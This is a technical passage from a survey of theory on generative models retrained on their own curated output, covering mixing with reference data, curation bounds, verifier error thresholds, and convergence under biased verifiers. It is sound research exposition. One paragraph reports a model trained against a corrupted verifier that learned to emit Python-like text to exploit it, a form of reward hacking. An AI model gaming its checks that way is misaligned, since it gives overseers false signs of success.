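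Bertrand and colleagues proved that the loop converges to $\theta^*$ from nearby if $\lambda(1+m) < 1/2$, where $m = L\varepsilon/\alpha$ measures misfit. Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the best model and the data, $L$ limits how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood changes from one data point to another, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at $\theta^*$. The condition allows less synthetic data when the best model fits worse. Even with a perfect model family, the synthetic share must be less than one third to satisfy it.

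That limit came from the method of proof. In their Theorem 2.2, Ferbach and colleagues bounded the same quantities more carefully and needed only $m < 1$ and $\lambda < 1/(2m)$. For a misfit of 0.1, the permitted synthetic share rises from 31 to 83 per cent. Each round multiplies the error in the parameters by at most about

$$\frac{\lambda(1+m)}{1+\lambda(1-m)}$$

which is exactly $s$ when $m = 0$, the same rate as for the perfect learner. Both theorems are local, so they don't cover a loop that starts far from $\theta^*$.

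With finite samples, each round adds a new error, which later rounds shrink. If each later round halves it, the total error is at most twice the error from a single round, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds. Every round can reuse the same fixed set of real data, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that each round needs fresh real data.

Bertrand and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 70,000 small face photographs, reusing all the real images in each round. Purely synthetic training diverged on both. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model stayed stable at every ratio they tried up to $\lambda = 1$, well beyond the range their theorem covers. On faces, the same kind of model was stable only below about $\lambda = 0.5$.

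Old output from the loop cannot replace reference data. Ferbach and colleagues show that if a perfect learner trains on all earlier models' output in fixed proportions, without a filter, the distribution stops changing. An early error then stays in the loop, whereas reference data would shrink it.

An anchored, unfiltered loop doesn't improve either. Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues conclude in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data* that improvement requires curation.

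### Selection moves the fixed point

Selection leaves a distribution unchanged only if all its outputs have the same reward. So if the curator prefers some outputs to others, even a perfect learner that already matches the reference data will move away from it, and the data distribution is no longer a fixed point.

With a very large pool we can calculate where the loop settles instead. The curation weight is then $e^{r(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the model's current average of $e^r$. At a fixed point, $p_*(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p_*(x)\,e^{r(x)}/Z$, and solving for $p_*(x)$ gives

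$$p_*(x) = \frac{(1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1 - s\,e^{r(x)}/Z}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which determines $Z$. Zhao and colleagues derived this formula, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also includes it as the case in which preferences stay fixed.

Take two outputs with rewards 0 and 1, each making up half of the reference data, and let $s = 0.5$. Write $q$ for the probability of the better output. The curator raises it to $qe/(1 + q(e-1))$, and mixing in the reference data gives the condition

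$$q = 0.25 + 0.5\cdot\frac{q\,e}{1+q(e-1)}$$

This is a quadratic equation whose only positive solution is $q = 0.675$. Starting from 50 per cent, the better output's share rises to 62, 66 and 67 per cent in the first three rounds and then hardly changes. The purely synthetic loop would take it to 100 per cent, and the first round alone would take it to 73 per cent, more than the mixed loop ever reaches.

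| Synthetic share $s$ | Better output leads by 1 | Leads by 3 | Highest possible for any lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 74% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 (no reference data) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*(Long-run share of the better of two outputs, with a 50/50 reference and a very large pool.)*

The last column is $(1+s)/2$, because the worse output always keeps at least $1-s$ of its original half.

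Ferbach and colleagues compare the mixed loop to RLHF, since both raise the reward while staying near a reference. When reward differences are small, the fixed point is, to first order, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$ (rescaled), which is the RLHF optimum with KL penalty $1/\lambda$. At $s = 0.9$, where $\lambda = 9$, the mixed loop therefore settles roughly where the purely synthetic loop would be after nine rounds, whereas the purely synthetic loop would keep moving.

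For large differences, RLHF can make a very bad output almost arbitrarily rare, but a mixed loop can't, because mixing in reference data preserves whatever that data contains, including things the curator was right to remove. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference answers about medical leaflets contain a dangerous dosage error, and the judge rejects every one it sees. With $s = 0.5$, the retrained model still makes the error at least 0.5 per cent of the time.

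### Bounds on the reward and the distance

The exact formula needs a very large pool. For pools of any size, Ferbach and colleagues prove two bounds for a loop that starts at the reference distribution. Theorem 2.3 concerns the reward. In terms of $s$, it says that in every round $t \ge 1$

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^r] + s(1-s)^2\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

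The proof uses the facts that selection never lowers the average of $e^r$ and that mixing reference data back in can't take the average below its reference value. Every model after the first contains a fraction $1-s$ of the reference distribution, so its rewards always vary enough for the curator to choose between samples.

The bound guarantees only a small gain. In the two-output example with $s = 0.5$, the average of $e^r$ starts at 1.86 and ends at 2.16, but the theorem guarantees only 1.89. The guaranteed gain also vanishes as $s$ approaches 1, although the true gain grows. For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues have a better bound, which multiplies the variance term by $s(1-s^t)$. In the same example, it guarantees about 2.00 in the long run.

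Theorem 2.4 limits how far the loop can move. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then in every round

$$D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

In terms of the synthetic share $s$, the condition is $s < 1/K$. It arises because one round of curation can multiply a probability by at most $K$. Let $R_t$ be the largest factor by which any output's probability exceeds its reference value after $t$ rounds. Then $R_{t+1} \le (1-s) + sK R_t$. If $sK < 1$, then $R_t$ never exceeds $(1-s)/(1-sK)$, and the logarithm of that number is the bound in the theorem.

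If a user chooses among four images and $s = 0.2$, the factors are at most 1.6 after one round and 2.08 after two, and they never exceed 4. The KL divergence therefore stays below $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The actual distance can be far smaller. Suppose the best outputs make up a tenth of the reference data, and one of them is always selected when the pool contains any. With the same $K$ and $s$, their share rises to about 20 per cent, and the divergence is only 0.04.

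The theorem's limit on the proportion of synthetic data falls as pools grow, from 25 per cent for pools of four to 5 per cent for pools of twenty and 1 per cent for pools of a hundred. The company whose judge picks the best of eight answers would have to add more than 70,000 reference answers to its 10,000 winners in every round.

This restriction depends partly on which distance one measures. Every output keeps at least a fraction $1-s$ of its reference probability, so the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_t)$, is at most $-\log(1-s)$ for any pool size. At $s = 0.5$, that bound is 0.69, and every output keeps at least half its reference probability, even with huge pools. But when $s$ is above $1/K$, Theorem 2.4 doesn't limit how much more common a favoured output can become.

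### The mixed runs on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their classifier-confidence experiment with real images mixed in at $\lambda = 1/2$. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, whereas they had become more and more unequal in the purely synthetic version. The average reward rose and then levelled off. Precision still increased, and the FID changed much less than before.

Theorem 2.4 probably doesn't explain this stability. At $\lambda = 1/2$, its condition holds only for pairs. With pools of 20, the likely size here, the condition requires a synthetic share below 5 per cent, but the run used 33 per cent. The experiments with points in the plane did use pairs, but they mixed real and synthetic data equally, and the bound becomes infinite at that ratio.

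A simpler explanation is that the reference data contributes directly to every class. With ten equal classes and two thirds real data, each class's share of a perfect learner's output must stay between 6.7 and 40 per cent, whatever the curator prefers. Theorem 2.3 does apply, since it has no condition on $K$, and the higher reward is consistent with it.

Wei and colleagues also tested a curator that at first preferred aeroplanes and whose tastes shifted slowly during the run. Without real data, aeroplanes made up over 95 per cent of the output by round 20. With half real data, drawn equally from all classes, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each still made up between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent. With 80 per cent real data, they each made up between 9.7 and 11.3 per cent. All eight figures are above the theoretical minimum, which is 5 per cent with half real data and 8 per cent with 80 per cent real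 data. These were mostly single runs with imperfect learners, but unlike the run at $\lambda = 1/2$, they varied the share of real data under a strong preference.

### Noisy choosers

People don't score pictures consistently, and they disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues add a random term $\varepsilon$ to each candidate's reward to represent both effects. With a very large pool, the curator then selects by

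$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\bigr]$$

which takes the place of $e^{r(x)}$ in all the formulas. The average is over $e^{r+\varepsilon}$, not over the reward itself, so divisive outputs have an advantage. Suppose everyone gives one picture a reward of 0, while half of people give another picture $+1$ and the other half $-1$. The mean reward is the same, but $Q$ is 1 for the first and 1.54 for the second. In a large pool, the divisive picture does as well as one that everybody rates at 0.43.

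The model of disagreement is limited because it gives each candidate independent noise, as if a different random person scored each picture in the pool. A single user who applied consistent tastes to all four pictures would produce correlated noise, which the model leaves out. For finite pools, the results also require the noise to have the same distribution for every output, which rules out a picture that is more divisive than the others.

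Theorem 2.4 shows that the loop stays near the reference, but not that it converges. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence under the same condition, $s < 1/K$. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One round multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $sK$.

To see why, consider two models a distance $d$ apart. We can pair their draws so that each pair matches except with probability $d$. Two pools of $K$ draws then differ with probability at most $Kd$, and when the pools are identical, we can pair the selections so that the same draw wins in both. Only a share $s$ of the training data comes from the winners, so each round multiplies the distance by at most $sK$. When $sK$ is below 1, the round is a contraction, and the loop converges to the same fixed point from any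 start. For $K = 4$ and $s = 0.2$, $sK$ is 0.8, so at most 11 per cent of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

They leave open whether the loop always converges when $s \ge 1/K$. There is reason to suspect that the threshold comes from the method of proof rather than from the loop itself. As $K$ grows, the synthetic share that the proof permits shrinks towards zero, yet for an infinite pool Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with any positive share of reference data, provided the reference gives the top-scoring outputs some probability. They also assume that $Q$ stays above some positive number and that the starting model's probabilities are at most a constant multiple of the reference's. The infinite-pool proof works because each round is a linear operation followed by rescaling, so they can use a distance that rescaling doesn't affect.

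Wei and colleagues give a finite-pool condition that doesn't depend on $K$, but it is very strict when preferences are strong. If rewards span a range of 1, it allows a synthetic share of up to 3.9 per cent, which improves on $1/K$ only for pools larger than 25. In their own experiments, where the possible range is 10, it allows about one part in a billion. The synthetic share in their runs was between 10 and 67 per cent whenever they mixed in real data, so the stability they observed is far outside what either condition guarantees.

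### Small errors in the reward

Zhao and colleagues' most practical result concerns a reward that is slightly wrong. They say a loop achieves "superalignment" if it meets two requirements. First, the average of $Q$ must stay above its starting value by some fixed margin in all later rounds. Second, as the largest error in the reward shrinks to zero, so must the greatest distance, over all rounds and in the limit, between the loop with the error and the loop without it.

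Purely synthetic loops fail the second requirement, because even a 0.01 difference in reward determines which of two outputs remains in the long run. If an error gives output B the higher reward instead of output A, the loop ends with only B instead of only A, and the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, the largest possible.

With reference data, the same error has a much smaller effect. For a very large pool and a 50/50 reference, the long-run share of A is as follows.

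| Synthetic share $s$ | A ahead by 0.01 | B ahead by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 0.99 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

For finite pools with $s < 1/K$, there is an explicit bound. If no reward is wrong by more than $\eta$, the two loops never differ by more than

$$\frac{\eta\,sK}{4(1-sK)}$$

in total variation, however long they run. For $K = 4$ and $s = 0.2$ this is exactly $\eta$, so an error of 0.01 can change the probability of any event by at most one percentage point. At $s = 0.24$, just below the threshold, the bound is six times as large. For infinite pools, they prove that the difference goes to zero with the error but give no rate. The table suggests why a rate would matter, since at $s = 0.99$ the loop is stable by their definition and still turns a difference of 0.01 into a large majority.

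"Superalignment" in this sense doesn't require the reward to agree with what people want. A curator that consistently prefers confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones can meet both requirements, because the definition compares the loop only with its starting point and with slightly altered copies of itself. Reference data prevents a small error in $r$ from determining the whole outcome. If $r$ is far from the true value $u$, reference data limits the damage only in proportion to its share of the training data. The probability of any event can then differ from its reference value by at most $s$.

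## How accurate a pass-or-fail verifier must be

Some outputs are either right or wrong, such as a computer program that must pass tests or the answer to a sum that must match an answer key. For such tasks, the curator can be a verifier. Most of the earlier theorems assumed a perfect learner, which left the curator no errors to correct. Two groups of researchers instead assumed a model that is often wrong and asked how accurate the verifier must be for the next model to improve. One group allowed the verifier to make many mistakes but analyzed only one round, while the other analyzed many rounds but assumed that the verifier never errs.

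### Counting the labels that pass

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) consider a generator that sorts examples into two classes, as a spam filter does. The generator gives the wrong label with probability $p$. A verifier keeps a correct label with probability $\varphi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, and a new model trains only on the kept labels.

Of all the generated labels, a share $(1-p)\varphi$ are correct and kept, and a share $p\psi$ are wrong and kept. The correct ones are in the majority when $p\psi < (1-p)\varphi$, which rearranges to

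$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.3$, the threshold $p_*$ is 0.75. Suppose the generator gets 700 of 1,000 labels wrong. The verifier keeps 270 of the 300 correct labels and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so most of the training data is correct. If the generator gets 800 wrong, the verifier keeps 180 correct labels and 240 wrong ones.

The threshold $p_*$ depends only on the ratio of $\psi$ to $\varphi$. A verifier that keeps 9 per cent of correct labels and 3 per cent of wrong ones has the same threshold as one that keeps 90 and 30 per cent, although the developer must generate ten times as many labels to get the same amount of training data. The threshold is one half with no verifier or one that accepts at random, and 1 with a verifier that never accepts a wrong label.

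Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the new model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the best possible classifier, is 100 per cent if $p$ is below $p_*$ and 0 per cent if $p$ is above it. The jump is abrupt because the new model is a linear classifier, which separates the classes using a single direction in the space of inputs. Correctly labelled examples pull this direction towards the true one, and wrongly labelled examples pull it the opposite way. Unlimited data averages out the random variation, leaving only the net pull. If 51 per cent of the kept labels are correct, the net pull is weak but points the right way, and its strength doesn't affect which class the model chooses. At 49 per cent, the direction reverses and the model chooses the opposite class every time.

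The jump is less sharp in smaller datasets. In the example with $p_* = 0.75$, if the generator's error rate is 74 per cent, then on average 51.3 per cent of the kept labels are correct. Wrong labels are still in the majority about 36 per cent of the time among 100 kept labels, and about 0.4 per cent of the time among 10,000.

More data doesn't always help. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, synthetic data filtered by a perfect verifier was as good as clean data. When the verifier's classification boundary was 15 degrees off, a model trained on the examples it kept did better with around 10,000 of them than with more.

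The theorem relies on mistakes being scattered. In its setting, any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so mistakes can't cluster on one kind of example, and averaging removes them. Even unfiltered labels with a 40 per cent error rate would produce a perfect model in this setting. But if a real generator got the same kind of question wrong every time, the model trained on its output would learn that mistake, however large the dataset.

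### Accuracy is not enough

A second model can serve as the verifier by keeping only the labels that match its own. Its $\varphi$ and $\psi$ then depend on its accuracy and on whether its mistakes coincide with the generator's. Suppose the generator is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the verifier is right 85 per cent of the time and errs only where the generator does, it keeps every correct label and 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones, so $p_*$ is 0.73. If it is right only 75 per cent of the time but its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, $p_*$ is slightly higher, at 0.75.

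*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates that earlier studies measured for verifiers of mathematical answers. The formula gives very different thresholds for some of these rates.

| Verifier | Keeps correct answers | Keeps wrong answers | $p_*$ | Correct share of kept answers if 80% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 20% |
| A language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.71 | 38% |
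| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 88% |
| A rule-based checker | 89.6% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

*(The language model and the rule-based checker judged answers to the same benchmark, MATH-500. The figures for the reward model come from other test sets, with artificially corrupted wrong answers.)*

The reward model rejects almost four in ten correct answers, yet its threshold is much higher than the language model's. A developer can compensate for rejected correct answers by generating more, but this doesn't change the proportion of wrong answers among those the verifier accepts.

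These rates also depend on which generator produced the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without an answer key and rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 per cent from a strong one. With the strong generator, $\psi$ is 0.83, so $p_*$ can't exceed 0.55. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but a developer who measured the verifier's accuracy in the first round could badly overestimate it in later rounds.

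### Matrix eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task with exact answers. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix, which standard software can compute. An answer counted as correct if its total relative error was below 1 per cent.

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the model was right 20.2 per cent of the time. With beam search, which keeps several promising answers at once, at least one of 50 answers, or beams, was correct for 60.4 per cent of the matrices. But the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for 19.2 per cent, slightly worse than greedy decoding. The model could often produce a correct answer but could not reliably select it.

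They next trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's greedy answers. Their simulated verifiers kept every correct answer and a fixed fraction of the wrong ones, which set $\varphi$ to 1 and let them choose $\psi$. Without verification, the new model was worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set. With perfect verification, accuracy nearly doubled. On their conference poster, Feng and colleagues also report that, at a looser tolerance of 2 per cent, accuracy rose from 67 to 95 per cent when they kept only the fifth or so of outputs that met the 1 per cent standard.

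Verifiers with a higher $p_*$ consistently produced better models, but the threshold matched the theory less well. With 10 million examples, the new model began to outperform the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65. The theory predicts a threshold close to the generator's error rate, and Feng and colleagues describe the result that way, but the error rate under greedy decoding was about 0.80. At $p_* = 0.65$ the verifier accepts 54 per cent of wrong answers, so about two thirds of the training answers were wrong, and the new model still did as well as the generator.

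One likely reason is that the theorem covers two-class problems, where all the wrong labels for an example are the same. Wrong eigenvalues can miss in many directions, and some miss by very little, so they compete less with the correct answer. Outperforming a generator that is right a fifth of the time is also much easier than reaching the theorem's perfect accuracy. For tasks like this one, $p_*$ is more useful for ranking verifiers than as a cutoff for accepting them.

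A further experiment suggests that the effect of selected data depends on which model is trained on it. The tolerance was 2 per cent, and the training set was a million generated examples, using the best of 50 beams for each matrix. A model trained from scratch on this data reached 84.0 per cent. Fine-tuning the generator on the same data raised it only from 66 to 74.1 per cent, and a model that had already reached 93 per cent fell to 87.3. Data from a weak generator can therefore harm a much better model even after selection.

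### News summaries

The second experiment used news summaries, which have no clear right or wrong. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They scored each summary by Rouge-1, which measures how many words it shares with the human one, and generalised $\varphi$ and $\psi$ to scores between 0 and 1.

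They compared several ways to select 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent of the generated summaries for training. An "oracle" kept those with the highest Rouge-1 scores. The other two selectors were language models, which kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose words they predicted best. One was the Llama-2 generator itself, and the other was the newer Llama-3, which was fine-tuned on the whole dataset and wrote better summaries than the generator.

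Training on a random eighth of the generated summaries, as many as the generator had trained on, produced a worse model than the generator. Training on the eighth that the oracle selected produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. The oracle needed a human summary of every article to make its selection, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without human summaries. Training on Llama-2's own selection also produced a better model than the generator, while Llama-3's selection did about as well as a random one.

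The measured values of $p_*$ matched this ranking, with Llama-3 below Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model selecting from its own output favours examples that are easy to learn, which helps when there are few examples. They add that Llama-3 is less correlated with the Llama-2 model that wrote the summaries, and that $p_*$ depends on this correlation as well as on each model's quality.

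The second point is hard to reconcile with their two-class model, in which a verifier of a given accuracy does better when its mistakes overlap less with the generator's. A low correlation should therefore have helped Llama-3. The preference for easy examples is a more natural explanation, since the selectors ranked summaries of different articles instead of checking each summary for mistakes. This may also be why self-selection worked here but not for eigenvalues. Llama-2 could choose among articles outside its original training set, which brought in new information, while the eigenvalue model only chose among its own answers to one question.

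### A perfect check and mostly wrong labels

A verifier can't help with a question that the model never answers correctly. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, add an outside source of answers for such questions and prove that the source can be very poor. Their result has three ingredients:

- a quality check that says, without error, whether an answer is good;
- a "weak labeller", such as a group of people, that gives good answers to at least a fraction $\beta$ of any set of prompts, without knowing which answers are good;
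- a "strong learner", which for each prompt reproduces exactly the frequencies of the answers in its training data.

In each round, the current model writes $K$ answers to every prompt. If any of them passes the check, the algorithm adds a passing answer to the training data with weight 1. If none passes, the labeller answers the prompt once. The labeller's answers enter the training data unchecked, with a small total weight $\alpha$. The learner then trains on the data from this and all earlier rounds.

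Theorem 6 guarantees that after $T$ rounds the model answers at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the prompts correctly, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, if

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K \ge \frac{2\ln T + \ln N}{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. Take 10,000 prompts, a labeller that is right 10 per cent of the time, and $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.05$. The first condition gives $36.9 + 20 + 1 = 57.9$, so 58 rounds are enough to reach 95 per cent accuracy. The second gives 174 answers per prompt in every round, or about 100 million answers in total. If the labeller is right only 1 per cent of the time, the algorithm needs 570 rounds and about 2,200 answers per prompt.

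The proof assumes the worst case, in which the first model gets everything wrong. All 10,000 prompts then go to the labeller, which answers 1,000 of them correctly. The second round has the remaining 9,000 prompts, and the third has 8,100. The total weight $\alpha$ is the same in each round but is shared among fewer prompts, so each new answer from the labeller weighs more than the one before. Consider a prompt that gets its first correct answer in round 3. Its two earlier wrong answers have weights 0.05/10,000 and 0.05/9,000, and the correct one has weight 0.05/8,100. This is 37 per cent of the three weights combined, so the learner gives the correct answer 37 per cent of the time.

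For prompts that take longer, this figure is lower but never falls below $\beta$, here 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the chance that all 174 attempts miss is about one in 90 million. In the next round, the check almost certainly finds the correct answer and adds it with weight 1, which far outweighs the earlier mistakes.

Amin and colleagues compare this to boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. After each step, boosting gives more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. The new algorithm likewise concentrates the labeller's effort on the prompts that the model still fails. Unlike boosting, which trains weak classifiers on good data, it combines a strong learner with weak outside data.

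The labeller is less weak than it sounds, because it must achieve the rate $\beta$ on any set of prompts, including those it has already failed. Taken literally, the definition requires it to answer any single prompt correctly, since the fraction correct on one prompt can only be 0 or 1. The proof requires less than that, and in the example it needs the 10 per cent rate only until about 250 prompts remain.

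The strong learner is also an idealisation. An answer with a weight of a few millionths would have almost no influence on a real network, and Amin and colleagues expect that a theorem about imperfect learners would require $\alpha$ to exceed some minimum. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the training set.

### Five rounds with Gemma

Amin and colleagues tested the algorithm with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python exercises (MBPP). They compared the full algorithm with an unfiltered loop, a loop that only filters, and a version in which the labeller answered randomly chosen problems instead of the failed ones.

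| Training | GSM8K, new problems | GSM8K, training problems, 8 tries | MBPP, new problems | MBPP, training problems, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 69.8% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 74.4% | 25.8% | 99.7% |
| Unfiltered loop | 15.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Filter only | 37.1% | 72.8% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Filter and labeller, random problems | 42.0% | 78.3% | 33.4% | 74.9% |
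| Filter and labeller, failed problems | 44.6% | 84.3% | 32.8% | 84.0% |

*(Loops ran for five rounds. With several tries, a problem counts as solved if any try succeeds.)*

Without a filter, the model got worse on both tasks. Filtering reversed this, and on GSM8K it matched training on human solutions. On MBPP, though, the filtered model solved no more of the training problems in 32 tries than the original model did, which fits the earlier result that selection can't add outputs the model never produces. The labeller's answers raised the share solved to 84.0 per cent. On new Python problems, the three filtered loops were too close to rank, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

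The original Gemma model served as the labeller in these experiments, in place of a group of people, and had a fixed number of attempts in each round. If any of its attempts at a problem was correct, it supplied only correct ones. The experiments therefore used the answer key to screen the labeller's output too, which the theorem's algorithm doesn't do. In a harder version, half of the labeller's answers were wrong, and accuracy on new GSM8K problems was still 43.8 per cent. Part of the gain could come from the extra attempts, since even the version with random problems beat filtering alone by 5 points.

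### One wrong acceptance

The theorem holds even when the labeller is wrong 90 per cent of the time, but it requires a verifier that is never wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, at random. In the first round of the example, the model writes 174 wrong answers to each prompt, so the chance that at least one of them passes is 16 per cent. About 1,600 of the 10,000 prompts get a wrong answer with weight 1. If the labeller later answers one of these prompts correctly, the wrong answer has tens of thousands of times the weight of the correct one, so the model will almost never produce the correct answer for the verifier to accept. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 100, 83 per cent of the prompts get a wrong answer with weight 1 in the first round.

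By contrast, a verifier with $\psi = 0.01$ would be excellent in Feng and colleagues' model, because the learner is different. Their linear classifier fits all examples with one rule, so correct labels on some examples outweigh wrong labels on others. Amin and colleagues' learner treats every prompt separately, so what it learns from other prompts cannot correct a wrong answer that has passed the check. A real language model is somewhere in between, because it generalises but can also memorise. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect filters to future work, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* lists their perfect verifier among the idealised assumptions of earlier theory.

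Even the check in their own coding experiment is imperfect, because MBPP has only about three tests per exercise. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a different small model's programs through a much larger set of tests, and 15.3 per cent of those that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. An audit of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the new ones found that about half were actually wrong. The original tests accept the same wrong program every time, so repetition doesn't average these errors out. But when Zhang trained models by reinforcement learning on each set of tests, those trained on the original tests were only 0.2 percentage points worse on new problems after 400 steps than those trained on the larger set.

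If a verifier's errors are random, repeated filtering can make up for a poor initial generator. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $\varphi/\psi$. With $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.3$, a generator that is right 10 per cent of the time has an error rate above the one-round threshold. But if the next model reproduces the mix of kept answers instead of adopting the majority label, it is right 25 per cent of the time, and its successors are right 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for reinforcement learning with random errors, where accuracy rises whenever $\varphi$ is greater than $\psi$, provided the model is sometimes right at the start.

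Errors that follow a pattern can reverse this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic by reinforcement learning with deliberately corrupted verifiers. Random errors mostly slowed training. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers contained the word at first, so the verifier's initial error rate was very low, and measuring the averages $\varphi$ and $\psi$ before training would not have revealed the problem.

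## Repeated filtering by a biased verifier

Random mistakes by a verifier can average out over repeated rounds, but a consistent bias pushes the model in the same direction each time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2026), analyzes many rounds of filtering by a biased verifier in a setting simple enough to solve. The verifier's best estimate of the right answer is somewhat off. Filtering still improves the model at first, because even rough information corrects random errors from a small training set. If the loop continues, the model converges to the verifier's best estimate.

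### The knowledge centre

The task is linear regression. Each output $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model has to estimate the true weights $\theta^*$. The first estimate comes from a least-squares fit to $n_0$ real data points.

The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center, and a ball of radius $r$ around it. It accepts a generated point if

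$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

In other words, some weights inside the ball must fit the point to within a noise allowance $\sigma_c$. The verifier's bias is the distance from $\theta_c$ to the true weights $\theta^*$. The theory assumes $\theta^*$ lies inside the ball, so the verifier never rules it out. The verifier doesn't reveal $\theta_c$ or $r$.

The loop uses real data only for the first fit. After that, each new model trains only on the outputs the verifier accepted in the latest round. Yi and colleagues place the synthetic inputs along fixed perpendicular directions, which splits the problem into separate one-dimensional ones. In each of these, the model is the mean of a bell curve with a fixed spread. Each round draws values around the current mean, keeps those inside a fixed interval around the verifier's centre, and averages the kept values to get the new mean.

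### One round

Suppose the first estimate is too high because of an unlucky sample. More of the generated values then lie above the verifier's interval than below it, so rejecting the values outside the interval lowers the average. If the first estimate is too low, filtering raises the average. This removes some of the variance that came from the small real dataset, but it also adds bias because the filter pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$ rather than $\theta^*$.

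Theorem 3.1 weighs the two effects. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}$$

compared with $1/n_0$ before it. Here $n_1$ is the number of accepted values. The other three quantities describe the noise that would pass the filter if the model were exactly right: $m_1$ is its mean, $m_2$ its variance and $m_3$ its third central moment, which measures lopsidedness. The filter cuts off the tails, so $m_2$ is below 1. If the verifier has no bias, $m_1$ and $m_3$ are zero.

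With 100 real data points, the squared error starts at 0.01. Suppose the verifier accepts values within 2 of its centre, which is 0.1 too high, and 1,000 values pass. The error falls to 0.0072, of which 0.0060 is left over from the first estimate. If the centre is 0.5 too high, the error rises to 0.021.

More synthetic data shrinks only the first term. Even with an unbiased verifier and unlimited samples, 0.0060 of the original 0.01 error would remain, so one round can't eliminate it. The error changes smoothly with the verifier's bias, without the abrupt jump in Feng and colleagues' two-class model.

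### Why the loop converges to the verifier's estimate

When the current mean is $\mu$ and samples are unlimited, the accepted values have average $T(\mu)$. Without a verifier, $T(\mu) = \mu$. With a verifier, raising $\mu$ slightly raises $T(\mu)$ by a smaller amount, because the accepted values must stay in the same interval. The slope of $T$ equals the variance of the accepted values divided by $\sigma^2$, and cutting off both tails of a bell curve always reduces its variance. The slope therefore never exceeds some number $\rho$ below 1, so $T$ is a contraction. Its only fixed point is the verifier's centre, where the filter removes equal amounts from both sides.

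Theorem 4.1 adds the sampling noise. With $p$ weights and $n_j$ accepted samples per direction in round $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta^{t}-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2t}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta^{0}-\theta_c\|^2 + p\,\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\frac{\rho^{2(t-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

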